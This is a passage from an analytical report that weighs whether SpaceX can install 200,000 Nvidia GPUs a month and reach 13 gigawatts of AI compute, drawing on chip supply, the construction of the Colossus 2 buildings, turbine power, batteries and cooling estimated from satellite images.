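Nvidia's forecast allows a rough estimate of that percentage. The company expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, from February 2027 to January 2028, which implies roughly $700 billion from data centers. At 200,000 a month, SpaceX would install 2.4 million GPUs in a year, filling about 33,000 racks. If Nvidia received $4 million per rack, the total would be $133 billion, or 19% of its data-center revenue. Adding 10 gigawatts would take 3.2 to 3.9 million Rubin GPUs, worth $178 billion to $217 billion at the same price per rack. The $4 million is a rough assumption, since a Rubin rack should sell for more but Nvidia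 won't receive the full price.

A fifth of Nvidia's output would be an extraordinary share for one company, though it is a reasonable reading of "very significant". Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would all be competing for the rest.

### The memory shortage

Every buyer of AI hardware faces the same shortage of memory. A GPU can only calculate as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers place stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* beside the processor. Each GB300 GPU carries up to 288 gigabytes, so a month of SpaceX's installations would need nearly 58 million gigabytes.

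In August, Musk said memory was the industry's current limiting factor. He estimated that output was growing by about 20% a year while demand grew by 200% or more. Those are round numbers, and he gave them while explaining why his computers would command high rents, but demand is indeed growing faster than output. If he is even roughly right about output, SpaceX can multiply its purchases only by taking memory that would otherwise go to other buyers.

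SpaceX doesn't have to find most of this memory itself, because Nvidia buys it and sells it as part of the GPU. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company's supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. These commitments help SpaceX because they are likely to put Nvidia near the front of the line for memory.

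Rubin makes the problem worse in one respect, because its racks also contain ordinary memory for their conventional processors. A full Rubin rack can hold 54 terabytes of it, about three times as much as a GB300 rack, according to Nvidia's specifications. Phones use the same low-power type of memory, so SpaceX will compete for it with smartphone makers.

Nvidia expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter. Shilov links a change in Nvidia's pricing for the next fiscal year to rising costs. If Nvidia raises its prices, part of the 75% revenue growth will come from the increase rather than from selling more GPUs. SpaceX would then need a larger share of the GPUs Nvidia makes to get the same number of chips.

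### Changing from GB300 to Vera Rubin

SpaceX can only keep up the GB300 pace in 2027 if Rubin arrives in sufficient numbers before the GB300s run out.

Rubin is not late. Nvidia calls it the fastest product ramp in its history, and Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies got it into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took. But output started low. If Nvidia earns at least the $3 million per rack assumed for the GB300, $20 billion would be at most 480,000 GPUs in the quarter, or 160,000 a month for all customers worldwide, which is less than the 200,000 a month that SpaceX alone wants.

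SpaceX was apparently not among the first recipients of Nvidia's Rubin racks. Nvidia's November filing lists them as shipping to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia did name SpaceX as an early adopter of Vera, the conventional processor in those racks, which confirms that SpaceX is preparing to use the platform but not how many GPUs it will get.

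A hall with enough power and cooling for 1,000 GB300 racks could support only about 620 to 750 Rubin racks, because each Rubin rack draws more power. Each also needs thicker power connections and more coolant. But assemblers should be able to build Rubin racks faster once they have the parts. Nvidia has removed the fans and internal cables from the server trays and says this cuts the assembly time for a tray from about two hours to five minutes.

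SpaceX may give up some of that advantage by using the simplified computer it designed for its AI satellites. The computer may cost less than Nvidia's standard rack, as Musk expects. But an assembler would have to learn to build it, and SpaceX couldn't rely on the months of experience that Google and Microsoft will have with the standard version.

If Rubin deliveries slipped, SpaceX's best option would be to keep buying GB300s. It would still install 200,000 GPUs a month, but they would add fewer gigawatts. This would work only while Nvidia keeps making GB300s in large numbers, and TSMC and the memory makers are already shifting production to Rubin. If a gap between GB300 and Rubin supply held SpaceX to half the pledged pace for three months, it would fall short by 300,000 GPUs, or 0.8 to 0.9 gigawatts of Rubin hardware.

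### How secure the supply is

The optimistic case is that Nvidia has good reason to look after SpaceX, whose deliveries so far already make it one of Nvidia's biggest customers. SpaceX has since signed for up to $51.3 billion of GPU equipment. It also buys only from Nvidia, which few buyers of its size do. The Decoder notes that OpenAI plans to use AMD and Amazon chips alongside Nvidia's, and that Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's. SpaceX may also have powered halls ready for the chips, which would give Nvidia even more reason to supply it.

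The same exclusivity leaves SpaceX without an alternative if Nvidia gives it fewer chips than Musk expects. The understanding he described dates from August, before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Colette Kress, the finance chief and now also interim chief executive, told investors that the past month had been "business as usual". Nvidia's supply agreements don't depend on one person, but a promise to one customer might if it was never written down. Nvidia is also re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan for compliance with US export rules, according to a *Taipei Times* report that Second Order by TKN cites. It is unclear whether this affects racks bound for Tennessee.

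Chip supply looks sufficient for the rest of 2026, so buildings or power would more likely be the cause of a missed target. Meeting the target in the first half of 2027 is plausible, but supply would be tight because SpaceX would need nearly all the GPUs in both known orders while changing hardware. From July to December 2027, it would need another 1.2 million GPUs just to keep the monthly pace, and far more to reach 13 gigawatts. The only sign so far of an order that large is the supply-chain talk from June.

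## Are the buildings being finished on time?

SpaceX finished its last building before the pledge months ahead of an outside forecast, but as of 6 December 2026 there was no public confirmation that it had opened another. Musk had said that Gun Range, a new data center with 220,000 GB300s, would be running by the end of November. The next one, Spam, is due in December, and without it SpaceX would probably end the year below its forecast of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts. In 2027, SpaceX would have to open nearly two buildings of this size every month.

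### The buildings at Colossus 2

Colossus 2 lies on both sides of the state line between Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. On 31 October, eleven days after the earnings call, Musk wrote on X that he had just walked the whole site twice. He listed 220,000 GB300s each for two buildings, Macroharder and Minihard. Gun Range would have another 220,000 for training, and Spam about 200,000 for *inference* (running finished models for users). *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) quotes Musk's post, which described Gun Range as "tracking to be operational by end of November" and said Spam would follow in December.

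The pledge of 200,000 chips a month therefore amounts to roughly one building a month.

On 24 September, before the pledge, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to TMTPost's *马斯克豪言：SpaceX数据中心GPU数量到年底翻一倍*. He expected 220,000 more GB300s to go into use the following week, another 220,000 in November and, with luck, a further 220,000 in late December. These batches seem to correspond to Minihard, Gun Range and Spam. If so, subtracting Macroharder's GPUs from the September total leaves 330,000 in the site's original building.

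| Building | GPUs, from Musk's figures | Due in use | Status on 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original building | 110,000 GB200s and 220,000 GB300s | Before the pledge | Running |
| Macroharder | 220,000 GB300s | Before the pledge | Running |
| Minihard | 220,000 GB300s | Early October | Running, perhaps not full |
| Gun Range | 220,000 GB300s | End of November | Unconfirmed |
| Spam | About 200,000 | December | Not yet due |

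Minihard, the site's third building, is the best evidence that SpaceX can build quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a construction log based largely on satellite images, recorded half a roof on the building on 15 June and projected completion around 25 February 2027. But Epoch AI counted three operational buildings in images from 28 October, according to *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026). The third is almost certainly Minihard, so it opened about four months earlier than projected.

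It may not have been full, though. Epoch AI had projected that the site's IT load would be 1,531 megawatts once the third building was complete, but estimated it at 1,246 megawatts from the October images. That would be enough for 580,000 to 660,000 GPUs, depending on how much power each one uses. Musk's figures for the first three buildings add up to 770,000.

SpaceX's accounts support a count closer to Musk's. The company reported 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate compute for 30 September. Subtracting about 0.3 gigawatts for the older chips at Colossus 1 leaves 1.4 gigawatts at Colossus 2, or roughly 730,000 GPUs. But nameplate compute includes all installed GPUs, while Epoch AI estimates how many the visible cooling equipment can support. Both counts could be right if SpaceX had installed tens of thousands of GPUs before it could cool them all. Epoch AI's estimate could also be too low.

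Most of Minihard's chips were apparently in place by the end of September, three weeks before Musk spoke to investors, so they contribute little to the pledge. For 2026, the pledge depends almost entirely on Gun Range and Spam. If both open on time with all their chips installed, SpaceX will add 420,000 GPUs in November and December, an average of 210,000 a month.

### Did Gun Range open in November?

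Nobody outside SpaceX has published a measurement of the site since the end of October. Epoch AI's website still showed the 1,246 megawatts on 30 November.

The latest news is a 6 December post in which Musk replied to that figure, writing that Colossus 2 "will be ~double that number within ~30 days", or about 2.5 gigawatts by 5 January. Winer notes that Musk didn't say which buildings would provide the increase. The figure was more than five weeks old by then, so Gun Range may already have been running. But if SpaceX had just opened a 220,000-GPU training cluster on schedule, this post would have been a natural place to mention it.

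When Musk promised the doubling, he was repeating his October plan with a few extra days to complete it. All five buildings, filled as he described, would hold 1.19 million GPUs. At the power per GPU implied by Epoch AI's log, the IT load would be about 2.55 gigawatts, almost exactly double the October estimate.

The available construction information suggests that the 30 November date was very ambitious. Gun Range is apparently the "data storage warehouse" of about 660,000 square feet that Southaven's aldermen approved on 1 September (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). The city's police and fire departments had trained on the 51-acre site, which would explain the name. SpaceX got it in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million toward new city facilities. The site is across from SpaceX's Southaven power plant, so power lines can be short.

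Musk's date was 90 days after that approval. SpaceX says in its registration statement that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. But that cluster had only 110,000 GPUs and went into an existing building. The 91 days also can't include all the preparation, because Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to late February 2025 and the first cluster to around 19 October, nearly eight months later.

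Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Gun Range will take about four months to build, so it would be finished around New Year if work began when it was approved. SpaceX could have started earlier, but the team's satellite images apparently showed no data hall standing on the company's newest sites in mid-September. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against the plans, complained that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished".

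Mississippi's regulators could also slow construction. *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the state was seeking penalties of $25,000 a day, $6.1 million in total, over allegations that SpaceX had built data centers without the right permits. The company wanted a single settlement. An order to stop work would be a much bigger problem for SpaceX than the penalties, which add up to about the price of one and a half GB300 racks.

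Gun Range most likely missed its date by a few days to a few weeks, though it could have opened on time without an announcement.

Even less is known about Spam, which is named after the Spam meat plant it will eventually replace. Harress asked SpaceX, eight Southaven officials and the state environmental regulator to confirm the project, and none answered. SpaceX could save time if it can reuse an existing structure, as it did with Macroharder. That building was a logistics warehouse of about 810,000 square feet, according to Cleanview, which tracks data center projects. It would be hard to believe that SpaceX could put up a new building by December when Harress could not get anyone to confirm the project in late October.

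SpaceX's total at the end of the year depends on these two openings:

| Buildings in operation on 31 December | SpaceX's total compute |
|---|---|
| First three at Colossus 2, plus Colossus 1 | 1.8 to 2.0 GW |
| The same, plus Gun Range | 2.2 to 2.4 GW |
| The same, plus Gun Range and Spam | 2.6 to 2.9 GW |

The ranges use 1.94 kilowatts per GB300 at the low end and Epoch AI's implied figure of 2.14 at the high end. Without Spam, SpaceX falls short of 2.5 gigawatts in both cases. It could still report a higher number if it had installed racks in buildings that weren't yet running.

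### Why a training cluster takes longer

Once a rack has power and cooling, engineers still have to test it and link it to the others. That takes much longer for training than for inference, so Gun Range should be the harder of the two new buildings to bring into use.

Training a large model divides the work among thousands of GPUs. Each one processes a portion of the data, and then they combine their results before starting the next step. They repeat this for weeks. Each step needs results from all the GPUs, so one slow connection can delay the entire cluster, and a failed GPU can halt the job until engineers or software route around it.

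Copper cables connect the 72 GPUs inside a rack, but data traveling between racks mostly goes through optical fiber and switches. Gun Range's 220,000 GPUs would fill more than 3,000 racks. Connecting that many GPUs at full speed typically takes three layers of switches with about one link per GPU at each layer, or about 660,000 links. Most of them need a transceiver (which converts electrical signals to light and back) at each end. Technicians have to lay the fiber, keep the connectors clean and find the bad links. SpaceX may have chosen a design with fewer links in the upper layers, but there would still be hundreds of thousands in total.

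An inference cluster needs a lot less of this. One rack, or a small group of racks, can hold a complete copy of a model and answer requests without exchanging much data with the rest of the building. SpaceX can therefore put racks into service in batches and take out a faulty one while the others keep working. If only half of Spam is ready on 31 December, that half can serve customers. Half of Gun Range could do inference or smaller training runs, but not the job SpaceX is building it for.

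The chips at Colossus 1 were installed and working, but SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centers, and rented it to Anthropic, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Gun Range should have fewer mismatches because all of its GPUs are GB300s. Linking it to the other Colossus 2 buildings for a single training run would be harder, since the original building still contains 110,000 GB200s.

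### Where the other 10 gigawatts would go

Gun Range's 220,000 GB300s draw about 0.43 gigawatts. To add 10 gigawatts in 2027, SpaceX would need 23 more buildings of that capacity, or nearly two a month. Larger buildings would reduce the number but would presumably take longer to build.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis have looked for these buildings using satellite images, local government filings and supply-chain contacts. On 3 November they reported 3.6 gigawatts under construction at several sites, some of them new. In total they had identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity.

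SemiAnalysis puts the build time at about five months for Minihard and four for Gun Range, though the Gun Range figure was still a forecast when it was published. The Minihard estimate is plausible given Epoch AI's log. There is no mention of a third building in the entry for 6 April, but Minihard's roof was half finished on 15 June and the building was running by 28 October. It must therefore have taken at least four and a half months to build and start running, and probably no more than seven.

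By mid-September the firm had found more than 2 gigawatts of new sites at Colossus 2 and at Starbase, the campus in southern Texas where SpaceX builds and launches its Starship rocket. Starbase has advantages because SpaceX already controls the land and has construction crews there. SemiAnalysis has published an image of the campus from 29 October.

The firm also expects a data center at Terafab, SpaceX's planned chip factory in Grimes County, Texas, based on a recording of company representatives talking to county officials. This one is more speculative and would have to be built from scratch. Harress writes that the Southaven development should eventually include six data centers, of which only three (Macroharder, Gun Range and Spam) have public names so far. Three more of the same size would add 1.3 gigawatts.

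How far 9 gigawatts is from 13 depends on what SemiAnalysis is counting:

- If it means 9 gigawatts of additional IT load, SpaceX would reach 10.7, which is 2.3 short of Musk's minimum.
- If it includes the existing 1.7 gigawatts, the shortfall is 4.
- If it means additional facility load, cooling and losses would take up a good part of it. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 needs about 1,680 megawatts in total for its 1,246 megawatts of computers. At that ratio, 9 gigawatts would support 6.7 gigawatts of IT load, and SpaceX would end up with about 8.4.

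The first reading seems most natural for the data centers, because the firm elsewhere describes its total of more than 9 gigawatts as "coming online". But the firm hasn't said publicly whether it means IT load or facility load.

With fourteen months left, a shortfall of a few gigawatts in identified sites does not mean SpaceX will miss the deadline. If SpaceX really can complete a building in five months, it could start one in July 2027 and open it by the end of December.

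The 3.6 gigawatts under construction is more informative for now. Added to the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX had in September, it would bring the total to 5.3. If construction takes five months, buildings under way in early November should be finished around the end of March. SpaceX would need about 5.5 gigawatts by then to grow steadily from 3 gigawatts at New Year to 13 a year later. So if the 3.6 gigawatts is IT load, SpaceX was building at nearly the pace needed for 13 gigawatts. If it is facility load, the buildings would support only about 2.7 gigawatts of new computers, and SpaceX would fall behind that pace around the middle of February.

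This is the strongest evidence for Musk's 2027 target, but outsiders can check only part of it. The free part of the SemiAnalysis article names several sites but doesn't break down the 9 gigawatts by site. Paying readers get more on SpaceX's likely power supply, another possible site and the prices of future contracts. The full database is sold as a separate subscription, which Knuhtsen and colleagues advertise throughout the article. They have a commercial reason to publish striking conclusions, although customers who invest based on their numbers would soon notice frequent errors. They did tell clients about Minihard in June, months before it opened.

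Press coverage adds little independent support. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* repeats the findings and credits them to "Semiaccurate", a different publication.

Epoch AI tracks 99 of the world's large AI data centers, which have a combined IT capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. SpaceX alone wants more than four-fifths as much capacity by the end of 2027.

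### Who is building it

SpaceX is moving people to Memphis to meet its deadlines. EconoTimes, citing Business Insider, reported that an internal email from early October offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven. Someone who arrived in mid-October would finish at the end of November, when Gun Range was due. Short assignments are a sensible way to staff one urgent project, but a poor way to staff two openings a month for all of 2027, because SpaceX would have to keep replacing people who had just learned the work.

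Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Musk is trying to buy hundreds of homes near the site, partly to house construction workers and partly because of complaints about noise. The need for worker housing is temporary, as the whole Southaven development should create only about 100 permanent jobs. But SpaceX would need large crews of electricians and pipefitters in Tennessee, Mississippi and Texas at the same time, and other data center builders want the same people.

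Jin (2026), in *Маск поселился в трейлере рядом с Colossus*, reported in September that Musk had moved into an Airstream trailer in Memphis to be near the project. "Moved" is probably too strong, because Cardozo reports that a month later Musk claimed to be in the city only up to four days a week. Staying in a trailer on those nights would be enough to explain the story.

Musk's presence may well speed up construction, since he can approve a purchase or a design change on the spot, but it is much harder for him to be present at several sites. If Starbase and Grimes County become as important as Memphis in 2027, crews will have to put up most of the buildings without him there.

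### How to tell whether a cluster is running

Nearly all the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building through chillers and fans that are visible from above. Epoch AI counts these in overhead images and estimates how many megawatts of computers they could cool. In September 2025 it counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX later said its first cluster there used about 210 megawatts. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes Epoch AI's public database, which combines such images with permit data.

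The amount of cooling equipment shows how much computing a building could support, and heat from that equipment shows that the computers are running. SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring, looks for warm cooling units in thermal images of another AI data center. It expects the first heat to be partial or intermittent while engineers test the systems, so a single warm image of Gun Range would show only that testing had begun. Steady heat from most of the units over several weeks would be good evidence that SpaceX was using the cluster. The cluster wouldn't have to reach its full rated power, because Epoch AI says AI data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity.

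It would also be evidence of use if a customer said it was running its models in a particular building, or if SpaceX said it had trained a new Grok model at Gun Range. SpaceX's fourth-quarter report won't show whether the buildings are in use, because it will give only the nameplate total for 31 December.

Permits, a finished roof, reports of deliveries and photographs of racks all come too early to show that a cluster is running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying exclusively on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check. Musk's statement that a building is "tracking" toward a date is a forecast, and even an announcement that Gun Range is "operational" could mean only that SpaceX has switched on the first few hundred racks. If Colossus 2 doubles by 5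 January, the increase could come from Gun Range, from Spam or from Minihard racks that were still idle in October, and only a count for each building would show which.

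## Are power and cooling keeping up?

SpaceX has enough electricity and cooling for the computers it runs now. Colossus 2 will probably be short of power once all five buildings are full, unless it can use turbines that its air permit doesn't cover. The gap gets much bigger in 2027. Analysts have found a little over 8 gigawatts of power for Musk's sites, but 13 gigawatts of compute would need 14 to 17. A lawsuit over the turbines could force SpaceX to switch off computers that are already running, but most of the other local disputes would only add cost.

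### Power before the grid arrives

A utility can't connect a customer this size quickly because it has to check that its network can carry the load, then build substations and often new power lines. The wait is more than five years in Virginia and some other busy markets, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of both sites as of May 2026. xAI brought in its own generators instead and started its first cluster four months after they began to arrive.

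Most of these generators are now gas turbines, which work like jet engines. The smaller ones come on trailers and can start soon after delivery. They are loud, emit nitrogen oxides (which help form smog), and burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large modern power plant, so they make most sense as a stopgap.

SpaceX has mostly moved Colossus 1 onto the grid. The Memphis utility was supplying 150 megawatts in May 2025, and Cleanview believes a second substation has since doubled that. Aerial photos once showed 35 turbines at the site, but only 12 remain, with a combined capacity of about 198 megawatts. Total supply is therefore about 500 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the computers need 340 megawatts.

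Colossus 2 had no utility power in May. Its Memphis building also lacks a large gas pipeline, so SpaceX generates electricity at a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven and sends it across the state line. Cleanview's timeline lists 27 turbines there at the end of 2025, with 495 megawatts of capacity. By mid-May, the firm counted 59, with 1.3 gigawatts. In November, ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of a Tom's Hardware article, reported 89 turbines and about 2.5 gigawatts.

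From May to November SpaceX added about 0.2 gigawatts of turbines a month, which is very fast by the standards of the power industry but too slow for the pledge. Installing 200,000 GB300s a month requires 0.43 to 0.51 gigawatts, including cooling and losses, or more than twice as much.

### What the batteries are for

The GPUs in a training run all pause together to exchange results, so a cluster's power use can jump up and down within a second. If half the load of a 220,000-GPU building fluctuated this way, the swing would be about 0.2 gigawatts.

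Turbines handle such swings poorly because they are heavy spinning machines. When the load suddenly drops, a turbine speeds up, and if it gets too far from its proper speed, safety systems disconnect it. Batteries respond within milliseconds, charging during the pauses and discharging during the bursts, so the load on the turbines stays nearly constant.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX is already installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, with more to come, and that this could become the world's largest battery installation. ServerNews reports 1,377 Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries. If the two figures describe the same equipment, each unit holds about 4.3 megawatt-hours, which is about right for a Megapack.

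Smoothing out the power swings in a training run takes only a small part of the 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage, because each swing is short. Fully charged, the storage could run the three buildings open in October for about three and a half hours, long enough to restart a failed turbine or get through a brief interruption in the gas supply.

ServerNews reports a 300-megawatt shortfall at Colossus 2 and suggests that batteries will probably cover it, perhaps with extra supply from outside. But batteries only store electricity, and a constant shortfall of that size would drain them in less than 20 hours. They can help only if demand regularly falls below supply and lets them recharge. This is plausible, since AI data centers usually average well below their full capacity.

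### Colossus 2's power balance

That shortfall also depends on two figures from ServerNews, which reports that environmental rules will let SpaceX generate only 1.24 gigawatts with its own turbines and that another 1.2 gigawatts come from the grid.

The first figure matches the air permit that Mississippi issued in March 2026 for 41 permanent turbines. Seventeen of them produce 16.5 megawatts each, sixteen produce 35 and eight produce 50, for a total of 1.24 gigawatts. These are separate from the mobile turbines, and SpaceX had installed none of them by mid-May, according to Cleanview. The November count of 89 may include some of them.

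The grid figure is harder to believe. Going from nothing to 1.2 gigawatts in under six months would be extraordinary, and the Memphis utility had been studying options between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts. The figure most likely includes supply that SpaceX expects to get later.

The site's power needs are also uncertain. ServerNews' numbers imply about 2.7 gigawatts. If filled as Musk described, the five buildings would hold 2.3 to 2.55 gigawatts of computers. With the cooling and losses Epoch AI estimated for the site in October, the buildings would need 3.1 to 3.4 gigawatts at peak.

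| Power available at Colossus 2 | Total | Against a peak need of 2.7 to 3.4 GW |
|---|---|---|
| All turbines and 1.2 GW from the grid | 3.7 GW | 0.3 to 1.0 GW to spare |
| All turbines, no grid | 2.5 GW | 0.2 to 0.9 GW short |
| Permitted turbines and 1.2 GW from the grid | 2.4 GW | 0.3 to 1.0 GW short |
| Permitted turbines only | 1.2 GW | 1.5 to 2.2 GW short |

These totals are a bit generous because they assume that every turbine works. Some will always be down for repairs.

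If the grid connection isn't ready, SpaceX can still open Gun Range and Spam in December by running every turbine it has and using the batteries to cover peaks in demand. The permitted turbines alone would not be enough. Even the three buildings open in October needed about 1.7 gigawatts at full load, well above what the permit allows, so Colossus 2 probably already depends on turbines without a permit.

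### Finding power for 2027

In their November article, Knuhtsen and colleagues compare more than 8 gigawatts of power "under Elon's management" with more than 9 gigawatts of data centers. The gap appears to be about 1 gigawatt, which would be a minor problem for a company that builds this quickly.

The gap is probably larger. If the 9 gigawatts counts only the computers, the sites need 10 to 12 gigawatts of electricity, and the gap is 2 to 4 gigawatts. The gap is wider still against Musk's target. Eight gigawatts of electricity can run 6 to 7 gigawatts of computers, about half of the 13 he expects. That is also less than the 9 or 10 gigawatts SpaceX would have if it switched to Rubin hardware and only kept installing the same number of chips each month.

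The firm's phrase could also cover power for Musk's other companies, which would leave less for SpaceX.

However, the estimate includes only what the analysts have found so far. They write that these sites go up so quickly that "the power supply is often identified mid-flight". This could mean that the analysts only discover the power source after construction has started, in which case part of the gap is a delay in the data. Or it could mean that SpaceX only chooses the source then, in which case it risks finishing a building it can't power.

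SpaceX would need another 6 to 9 gigawatts to reach 14 to 17. That would take 170 to 260 of the 35-megawatt turbines in the Southaven permit. Much larger turbines exist, and Cleanview lists an order for five from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan, totaling 1.9 gigawatts, though the 8 gigawatts may already include them. Large turbines take longer to build and install than trailer-mounted ones, and buyers often wait several years for them.

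Many competitors want the same equipment. SemiAnalysis expects US data centers to have more than 40 gigawatts of on-site power by 2028. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, SpaceX's main rental supplier, has already committed about 1.1 gigawatts, two-thirds of its order book, to SpaceX, so it can't offer much more without new turbines. SpaceX has also started to buy equipment outright, including a fleet of mobile turbines for about $2 billion. Because it owns the fleet, SpaceX can move it between sites, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe such moves as part of the company's plan.

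Running 14 to 17 gigawatts of turbines at full power would take roughly 3 to 4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 3% to 4% of US consumption. The country produces enough gas, but delivering it to each site is the bigger problem, because every new site needs a pipeline that can carry its share.

### Getting the heat out of a GB300 rack

A GB300 rack gives off about 140 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as 90 electric space heaters. Fans would have to push nearly 12 cubic meters of air through the rack every second to remove that heat if the air warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. Water warming by the same amount could remove it at a flow of about 3.3 liters a second.

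Liquid cools the hottest parts of the rack. Each processor has a metal cold plate on it, and coolant flows through narrow channels in the plate, absorbing heat. Pumps move the coolant to a heat exchanger, where it warms water in a separate loop that runs outside. Keeping the loops separate protects the narrow channels from dirt in the second loop's larger pipes and prevents an outdoor leak from draining the racks. Fans cool the parts without cold plates.

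SpaceX uses two kinds of outdoor equipment to cool the water, dry coolers and chillers. A dry cooler is a big radiator with fans, like the one in a car, and it can't cool the water below the outside air temperature. A chiller can, because it contains a refrigeration circuit, but its compressors use a lot of electricity. Liquid-cooled racks can run on fairly warm water, so dry coolers can do most of the cooling, with chillers for hot afternoons and for equipment that needs colder air or water.

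Epoch AI's construction log shows SpaceX following this path. The first cluster at Colossus 2 relied on chillers. By January 2026 a large array of dry coolers was almost complete, and more arrays followed. For the third building, Epoch AI projected a total of about 1,390 megawatts of permanent cooling, less than the 1,531 megawatts of computers it expected. It thought mobile coolers could supply the difference.

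Cooler weather helps SpaceX for now because dry coolers remove more heat and gas turbines produce more power in cold air. Both advantages disappear in a Memphis summer, so a building that opens in December with barely enough cooling or power equipment may have to reduce its computing in July.

### Why prepare 20 gigawatts for 13

Manufacturers mostly build large chillers to order. Each one needs compressors, metal coils, electric drives and controls from other suppliers, and a shortage of any of them delays the whole unit. When every data center developer orders at the same time, a buyer can easily wait a year. Crews then have to lift the units into place, connect and flush the pipes, and test everything under load. Transformers and switchgear have similar problems. Yu (2026), in *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm*, also identifies power equipment as the limiting factor.

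The first chillers at Colossus 2 could support about 1.65 megawatts each, so adding 10 gigawatts of computers would take about 6,000 chillers of that size.

Thirteen gigawatts of computers need 14 to 17 gigawatts of power and cooling, and SpaceX has to order more than that because some of it will arrive late. In August, Musk was targeting 20 gigawatts and expected to have 15 ready after delays. Those 15 could support 11.5 to 13.6 gigawatts of computers, so the 20-gigawatt target is only just enough for 13.

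Some surplus is unavoidable because a spare chiller in Texas can't cool a rack in Memphis. Each site also needs spare pumps and cooling units, because a GPU without coolant overheats within seconds and has to shut down.

Building more power and cooling than needed is fairly cheap compared with leaving chips idle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for everything else, including land and buildings. If chips last five years, a gigawatt of them loses more than $400 million in value every month, whether or not they are running. SpaceX would also lose the rent on idle chips, and a few months of these losses would equal the cost of many chillers.

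Musk has good reasons to prepare 20 gigawatts of power, but that isn't evidence that SpaceX has ordered it. Analysts have so far identified about 40% of that amount.

### Estimating a site's capacity from its chillers

To turn a satellite image into megawatts, Epoch AI uses a model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and measures their size and the number of fans. The model converts these into cooling capacity, and two formulas do the rest:

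- IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × the site's peak ratio of total power to IT power

The overhead in the first formula accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. In the second formula, Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

By Epoch AI's own analysis, 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Omaha, the model gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

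For Colossus 2, a factor of 1.4 either way on the October estimate of 1,246 megawatts gives a range of 890 to 1,740. If Minihard had been full, the site would have needed about 1,500 to 1,650 megawatts, which is within that range, so the estimate can't show whether Minihard was full.

Epoch AI's figures for the site are also not fully independent of SpaceX. SpaceX's registration statement gives 210 megawatts for the first cluster, 220 for the second and more than 400 for the next expansion, a total of 830. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to include other IT equipment. Applying that to SpaceX's running totals gives 239, 490 and 946 megawatts, exactly what Epoch AI published for the three stages. The satellite images served as a check. In June, the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the turbines about 900, close enough to make SpaceX's figures credible.

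In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but Epoch AI, using the images, found only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The model's usual error is far too small to explain the difference.

The same test will work for his latest promise, because the added cooling equipment would be easy to see in a new image. If Colossus 2 doubles by early January, SpaceX must have added cooling for about 1,250 megawatts since October, equivalent to about 750 of those first chillers.

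### Water

Cardozo reports that residents of South Memphis worry about the site's water use as well as its air pollution. A data center's water use depends mainly on how it removes heat. Cooling towers evaporate water, and would use about 9 million gallons a day to remove a gigawatt of heat. The equipment Epoch AI lists for Colossus 2 is all air-cooled. Its water circulates in closed loops, so SpaceX needs a large amount to fill them but much less afterward.

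xAI's answer to the complaints was a recycling plant, which it announced in 2025. It would clean wastewater from a Memphis treatment works for industrial cooling, so that xAI would take less from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. The planned capacity was about 13 million gallons a day, enough to evaporate away the heat of nearly 1.4 gigawatts of computers.

Air cooling uses more electricity, especially in summer, but it means a late recycling plant shouldn't delay any GPUs at Colossus 2. The plant matters more for the aquifer and for SpaceX's standing in Memphis.

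### The lawsuit over the turbines

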